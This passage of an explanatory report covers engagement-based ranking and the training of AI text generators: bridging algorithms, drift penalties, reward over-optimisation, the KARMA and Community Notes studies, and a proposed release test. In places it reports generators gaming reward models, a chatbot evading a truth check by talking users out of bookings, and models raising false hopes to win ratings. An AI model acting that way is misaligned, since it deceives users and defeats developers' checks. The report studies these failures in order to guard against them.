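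The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds use past visits to choose the next posts. The method can't distinguish compulsion from real value if both last equally long. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of the model, and they warn that a platform could maximise its daily users by making sessions so moreish that people keep coming back on impulse.

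### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking rewards content that people who usually disagree approve of. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like post A, while 45% of each group like post B. With equal numbers of readers from each party, a feed that ranks by total likes puts A first, 50% to 45%. If the feed instead scores each post by the lower of the two parties' percentages, B ranks first, 45% to 10%.

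X uses this principle in Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts. In June 2025 it began testing a version for ordinary posts, according to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). Contributors with different viewpoints rate posts that have received some early likes, and X uses the ratings to develop an algorithm that finds posts with broad appeal. X said at the time that the ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach but might later help promote posts, according to Social Media Today.

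The best test of related ideas is a six-month experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or to one of five alternatives:

| Alternative feed | Change in hostility between parties |
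|---|---|
| Promotes posts with traits such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Does the same and demotes insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Replaces political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replaces political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Adds news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

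Across all five feeds combined, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the result of Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment. Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers detected no change in well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

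Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content doesn't necessarily conflict with a business based on engagement. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These changes are small and were measured only on desktop computers, so they are weak evidence about phones, where most people read their feeds. Still, the result for X suggests that its algorithm in 2024 wasn't even keeping users active for as long as it could have.

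Only the fourth feed in the table fits the strict definition of bridging, and it did poorly. It had no significant effect on hostility, and it was the only feed that significantly reduced time on X. But the feed relied on GPT-4o-mini to predict what an average Republican or Democrat would find valuable, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked its predictions. X's pilot may work better because it asks actual people.

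Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall (−0.038 standard deviations on an index covering meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting or harmful content). Most of the decline came from the added news and the posts challenging stereotypes, perhaps because they displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. Its lead may be partly due to luck, since it is the best of five noisy results.

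People can game bridging as well. Both sides may enjoy an attack on a third group, and fake accounts can pose as members of the other side. Scores based on a post's wording are even easier to exploit. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. A text generator rewarded by that classifier would have learned to write longer comments.

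### Hidden like counts

Hiding the public like count under a post is meant to reduce envy and status-seeking, and perhaps to stop readers from liking posts just because they are already popular. An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

Hiding counts by default has a far larger effect than offering the choice to hide them. According to internal Meta documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid their counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Some people never open the settings, so this doesn't prove that 35% preferred hidden counts. It does suggest that the share of people who turn on an optional feature is a poor measure of how many would accept it.

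Platforms can hide like counts and still use them to rank posts, so authors may chase likes as hard as before. Hiding counts from everyone except a post's author could also deprive outsiders such as Krishnan and Evans of the public engagement data behind Walter's rewards, while the platform's own developers would keep theirs. The designers may not have intended this effect on generators.

### User controls and chronological feeds

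Controls let people state their preferences directly, but most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users had used any control other than following accounts. Prompts and better placement increased use, and one platform raised it as much as tenfold.

Even well-known controls may be hard to find. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44% of 300 surveyed adults didn't know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew about it used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. But in the researchers' tests, YouTube's feedback controls had little effect on the recommendations people get while watching a video.

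Newer tools such as MySky, a feed for Bluesky, give people more control by letting them adjust where the feed finds posts and how it ranks them. MySky also factors in whether a post seems constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that it had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. People who seek out such a feed are unlikely to be typical. Very few users change defaults, so somebody still has to decide which values the default feed should reflect, according to Stanford HAI's commentary.

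People are clearly less active on chronological feeds. In Guess and colleagues' 2020 experiment, switching to a chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The difference may partly reflect less compulsive scrolling, but it also includes posts that people would have been glad to see but missed because they weren't online at the right hour.

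Chronological feeds can also contain worse material. In the 2020 experiment, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds had used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, so switching to chronological order removed some protection.

Chronological order rewards authors who post constantly, which takes very little effort with AI. If a user follows 100 people who each post 14 times a week and one account that posts 160 times a week, that account supplies about 10% of the feed. A platform could limit how many of each author's posts appear, but the feed would then no longer be strictly chronological.

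### Legal duties

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental well-being, children and public debate, and to consider the design of their recommender systems in doing so. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

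The Act doesn't ban engagement-based ranking. A list of the country's most-liked posts involves no profiling of the reader, so it could satisfy Article 38 while still rewarding bait. Article 38 also doesn't require the option without profiling to be the default. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* tells people who want videos that aren't personalised to use the search function in the Feeds tab, which few are likely to come across by chance.

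Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers under pressure from nearly all US state attorneys general, according to DiResta and Kramer (2026) in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. They take this as a sign that Meta's apps are easier to change than the company had long claimed.

### Whether better measures cost revenue

Companies can object that any move away from engagement costs money. This objection is well supported for chronological feeds. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, notes that feeds ranked by engagement consistently keep more users in the long run than chronological feeds do, and advertisers pay for users' attention.

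The objection is much weaker against adding other signals to a ranked feed. Engagement rose when Facebook used interest surveys, and YouTube's watch time recovered after it demoted tabloid-style videos. Platform practitioners writing for Lawfare argue that companies that want to last have to look beyond engagement. Companies prefer to publicise their successes, so the full record is probably more mixed. But Facebook's two-year holdout gave a similar result, which became public through a journalist's book rather than a company announcement.

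These results cover activity and retention, which are only rough guides to profit. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's results may not want a change that takes two years to pay off. Cunningham observes that individual teams often have short-run engagement targets, so a company can pass up a change that would benefit it as a whole.

The successful tests are also biased, because platforms tend to keep only the changes that didn't hurt retention. These tests don't show what would happen if a feed helped people stop when they wanted to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If a platform eliminated all of that use and earned the same amount for each remaining minute, it would need about 45% more users to make up the lost revenue. Facebook could hardly find that many more, because it already has billions of users.

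## Design choices in training the generator

When a platform changes its ranking formula, authors adapt at their own pace. A developer who trains a generator has more direct control and can decide what the model learns from a click, how much training can change the model, and which drafts to withhold from readers. Some of these choices address the prediction gap by making a reward model's errors harder to exploit. The developer may also have to change what is rewarded to narrow the welfare gap.

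### Limits on drift

Meta's advertising system subtracted a penalty for drift from the starting model. In theory, such a penalty has an exact effect. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and β × drift, then

new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With β = 1, a text that scores two points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it. With β = 0.5, it becomes about 55 times as likely. Two points gained through a clear offer count exactly as much as two points gained through a false promise, so the penalty limits how much the generator changes but doesn't steer the change.

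A large enough error can also overwhelm the penalty. Suppose one draft in a million contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 20 points. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the trick by about 485 million, so the generator uses it almost every time. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When reward errors have a heavy enough tail, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty and be no more useful than the starting model.

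Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements, and the researchers optimised text against the small models while the large one kept score. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the curve fitted

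true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of drift, and a and b depend on the reward model. Best-of-n selection has a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true gain is 0.90 with 16 drafts, peaks at 1.00 with about 147, and falls to 0.81 with 10,000. Drift grows so slowly with n that a developer would have to generate an enormous number of drafts to do much damage. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a drift penalty to it worked about as well as simply stopping early.

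Later work has mostly extended this result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Meta's twelfth chat model probably showed the same pattern with real users, and the company's later limit on win rates is a rule of thumb for stopping before the peak. But Gao and colleagues measured only the prediction gap, so if their large reward model had scored bait highly, they would have counted bait as a success.

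Drift penalties may also prevent harm that no reward model measures. In *In-training defenses against emergent misalignment in language models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) studied models that become harmful on many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. They compared several defences used during training, including a drift penalty and mixing in safe examples. According to El and Zou's summary, defences such as the drift penalty reduced misalignment but made the models perform worse. El and Zou trained their own models without a drift penalty, so their experiment can't show whether one would have prevented Qwen's extra unsupported numbers, or how much of Qwen's gain in win rate it would have removed.

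### Several reward models and newer data

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust any text on which they disagree. Suppose three of them score a plain text 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and a strange one 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0. The strange text has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.1, but the plain one wins if only the lowest score counts. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that such cautious scoring greatly reduced over-optimisation in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles also helped, but that the reward models often shared the same errors, which the generator learned to exploit.

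Shared errors are a particular worry when reward models are trained on engagement. Three models trained on the same clicks will probably all have learned that withholding an answer makes people click, and adding a fourth would not help. A model trained on people's responses to a different question, such as whether they were glad they had clicked, would be more useful.

New data can correct a reward model's errors, while drift penalties and ensembles only limit their effects. Meta's chat team found that its reward models became outdated within months, and Nextdoor checked its predictions against new clicks every day. People's reactions to the generator's recent output are especially valuable because they cover the text that training has just made common.

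### What KARMA learned from Reddit

Developers also choose what information a reward model receives and which conversations the generator trains on. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) varied both. They trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities, using karma (upvotes minus downvotes) as the signal. A comment counted as a success if it earned at least 40% of the score of the comment above it, which roughly adjusts for community size. The reward model was given the conversation but not the community's name, the author or the time. It classified 71% of unseen comments correctly.

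They then used this reward, with a drift penalty, to train six models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on ordinary chatbot conversations, so that Reddit influenced it only through the reward, and another on Reddit threads. Toxicity fell in five of the six models trained on ordinary conversations, but in only three of those trained on Reddit threads, and it rose in the other three. Keeping Reddit threads out of the generator's training therefore seems to have removed some of the harm.

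It didn't protect truthfulness. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
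| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

The abstract reports a loss of factuality in every condition, but all three Pythia models improved on this test after training on Reddit threads. Two of them, one 14 times the size of the other, ended with almost the same score. Perhaps training damaged both in a way that happens to raise scores on the test.

The fall in all six models trained on ordinary chats is more convincing. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favours less factual text. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by one percentage point at most, so a loss of knowledge alone doesn't explain the fall. A comparison with models trained on the same chats but with a reward unrelated to karma would make the case stronger. El and Zou's experiment would also benefit from a further comparison.

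Scott and Roberts also built a reward model that took the community's name and the time of posting as input. It predicted karma better than the original reward model, but Falcon 1B became more toxic and more sycophantic when trained against it. This is probably because the new model could predict karma partly from the hour and the community, which carry no information about writing for the generator to learn. Pythia 1B did not get worse on either measure, so the finding rests on one small model. Still, it is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

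KARMA was meant to help models "read the room", but there is little evidence that it did. On a test of recognising jokes, the models trained on ordinary chats gained at most 1.6 percentage points and ended with scores between 50% and 53%. No human rated the replies or posted them to see whether they earned more karma. Scott and Roberts list political bias, long answers and resistance to hostile prompts among the things they did not test.

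### Ratings after the consequences

Predicting karma or clicks more accurately does not close the welfare gap. One way to narrow it is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that someone who rates an answer immediately has to guess how useful it will turn out to be. For example, a shopper who is told that a television has the feature they asked about may rate the answer highly before discovering that the feature is missing. A model trained on such ratings can get high ratings by raising false hopes.

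Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what happened after the advice before collecting the rating. Models trained on these hindsight ratings misled users less and served their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, and they also did better in a study with human participants. The experiments concerned advice with a checkable outcome, such as whether a purchase met the buyer's needs, but it is harder to simulate whether an evening of chat was worthwhile.

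A developer could ask users the morning after a notification whether it had been worth opening. Few people would answer, and some would have forgotten the message. Waiting also doesn't help if the generator has meanwhile changed what the user wants, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. But a late answer would be less influenced by a pleasant farewell than a thumbs-up is.

### Truth and harm as limits

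If a developer adds a truth score to the reward, predicted clicks can still outweigh inaccuracy. For example, if a false detail gains three points for predicted clicks and loses two for inaccuracy, training will favour it. The developer can instead set a limit, discarding any draft that fails a check, however many clicks it might get.

Such a limit need not reduce predicted engagement much. Suppose a developer writes 16 drafts of each post and about one in 20 contains an unsupported number, as with the trained Qwen. Discarding those leaves about 15 drafts. The best of 15 is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean in predicted engagement, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16. The reduction is larger if the discarded drafts are also the most engaging, but in that case the developer learns that the false drafts were a source of the engagement.

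Text that stays close to a source is easier to check, because a reviewer or a second model can compare the two. Nextdoor went furthest by having ChatGPT extract subject lines from the post itself. Giving a generator the source doesn't guarantee accuracy, since El and Zou's models were given the article and still got the numbers wrong. Fact-checking also doesn't control tone. In one of El and Zou's election examples, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while both trained versions described an "assault" on it by the "radical progressive left". The candidate may well hold that view, so a comparison with the source might find no error.

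The generator also needs separate limits on falsehood and harm, because a post can have either fault without the other. If developers use a check to select training data, the generator can learn to evade that check. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment did this when it stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them. Developers should therefore keep at least one check out of training.

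### How Community Notes scores a note

Instead of limiting a reward based on popularity, a developer can apply the principle of bridging-based ranking to the reward itself. The largest trial of this idea for AI-written text is X's Community Notes, whose volunteers propose short, sourced notes and rate each other's. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring rule under the programme's original name. The rule predicts every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, from four parts:

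predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It works out a viewpoint number for each rater and each note from the pattern of ratings alone, by choosing all the numbers to minimise

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squares of μ, leniency and score) + 0.03 × (squares of the viewpoints)

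Using a note's score to explain its ratings costs five times as much as using viewpoints. The algorithm therefore puts approval down to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and only the approval left over raises the note's score. In the 2022 version, the calculation went as follows:

1. Leave out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the formula and label the notes provisionally. A score of at least 0.40 means helpful, −0.08 or lower means not helpful, and anything between needs more ratings.
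3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, and those who had themselves written too many poor notes.
4. Fit the formula again without them and apply the same thresholds.

As a simplified example, suppose that 90 of a note's 100 raters have viewpoint 1 and ten have viewpoint −1, all with average leniency, and that μ = 0.30. If 95% of the majority and 25% of the minority approve of note A, and 80% of each group approve of note B, A would win a simple vote by 88% to 80%. If we ignore the penalty terms, the formula gives A a viewpoint of 0.35 and a score of 0.30, and B a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.50. Only B passes 0.40 and appears under the post.

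Besides approval, Wojcik and colleagues tested how notes affected belief and engagement. In a survey experiment, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post's main claim. In live A/B tests, people shown notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. These results are for notes that people wrote, mostly without knowing how to score well on the formula.

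### AI note writers on X

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. In their training method, a reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft, the scoring rule would turn these predictions into a note score, and the generator would learn to raise that score. They warned that a model could learn to write notes that persuade everyone but are wrong, which they called "helpfulness hacking", and that notes could converge on one bland style.

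The 2025 Supernotes experiment tried the selection half of this plan. A language model combined the existing notes on a post into many candidates, and a model trained on past ratings picked the one that a varied group of raters seemed most likely to find helpful. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. But they were recruited for a study, not people using X, and Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that recruited judges may respond partly to what they think a study expects.

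Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web, decided whether a post needed a note, and published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The AI notes reached helpful status less often (13.1%, compared with 18.0% for the human notes). But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and collected fewer ratings, and the scoring rule pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

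On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters who found fault with a note called AI notes biased or badly sourced less often than human ones, but called them incorrect about as often (24.0% versus 22.6%). So AI notes rated better mainly because of their tone and sources. These raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% versus 25.7%), partly because the AI corrected jokes. The AI writer used only prompts and filters, so the test can't show what training on ratings would do.

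*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme at X's parent company, describes X's own AI writer. Two Grok models draft notes, one of them trained further on what raters had found helpful. Other models then discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One compares each draft with the 100 latest successes and the 100 latest failures, which brings in fresh data without retraining. Another checks that any picture or video cited as the original matches the one in the post. After publication, a further model monitors the ratings and can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

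X also limits how much AI writers can publish, according to their record:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

A writer with 15 helpful and five unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit is 500 a day. An AI writer that floods the site with poor notes therefore soon loses the ability to do so, whereas BIGBEN loses nothing when a post fails.

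In June 2026, X's writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. These results are impressive for speed and coverage, but they measure approval, and Miller and colleagues' main evaluation doesn't measure how often the notes were wrong. It also combines the two Grok models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on ratings.

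The reward also influences which posts get a note. Writing a note on a false claim can only lower a writer's hit rate if the two sides will never agree about it. X's writer uses a model to skip posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note. In the largest feed of candidates, this step reduced the writer's coverage of posts with successful human-written notes from 73% to 56%. Some of the skipped posts presumably had too few readers to matter, but others may have been the contested ones where a correction would have been most useful.

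More human feedback hasn't automatically helped. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. Revision improved the notes, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of AI-only notes and 9.0% of human-only notes. At least half of the revised notes had five or fewer raters. A note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, so most of them had no chance, regardless of quality.

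A few AI writers also produce a growing share of the notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day in the programme's early months. By May 2026, Indicator reported, eight bots were writing half of all notes, and power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". A month later, X's own writer accounted for half of the successful notes. People still decide which notes appear, but more of the drafts they choose from now come from a single writer that has learned their preferences.

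### A release test

The test below compares a generator tuned for engagement with the same generator before tuning. It combines ideas from the work cited above. No company seems to have published results from the full test, and the thresholds are only examples.

| Check | How to run it | Release only if |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Give each version to random users for at least a month, and ask a sample the next day whether the messages were worth their time | A fall of more than two percentage points is very unlikely |
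| Truth | Have both versions write from the same sources, and have reviewers who don't know which is which look for errors | The error rate hasn't risen beyond a limit set in advance |
| Vulnerable users | Test conversations with people at risk separately from the rest | The tuned version causes no serious harm that the untuned one avoids |
| Stopping | Save versions throughout training and run the checks on each candidate | The version is the last one before any check fails |

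The welfare answers must stay out of all training, including the reward model's, or they become another score to maximise, like the thumbs-ups that misled OpenAI. The comparison should run for at least a month because the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots faded over that time. The sample should include people who ignored the messages. If about 80% of users are satisfied with each version, the developer needs roughly 6,300 answers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of two percentage points in satisfaction.

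The truth check would need about 3,800 texts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. The untuned model should generate its set of texts several times, because El and Zou's untrained models varied considerably between runs. Reviewers should look for invented quotations and exaggerated feelings as well as wrong numbers. KARMA's results suggest adding some general factual questions, since a model can become less truthful on subjects its training didn't cover.

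The third check can't rely on averages. If people at risk take part in 2% of conversations and the generator gives a dangerous reply in 1% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 15,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. About 300 would be enough if they all came from people at risk. Developers would have to begin with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, and have clinicians review the replies. After release, reviewers could concentrate on real conversations that mention self-harm, drugs or dependence on the chatbot.

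The developer should write down the stopping rule before training begins, while no one knows how much engagement will be lost by following it. If version six passes every check and version seven gets 5% more clicks but fails the truth check, the developer should release version six. Repeated testing weakens the rule, because a developer who tries 20 versions will eventually find one that passes by luck. The chosen version should therefore pass the checks again, with new users and new texts, before it is released to all users.
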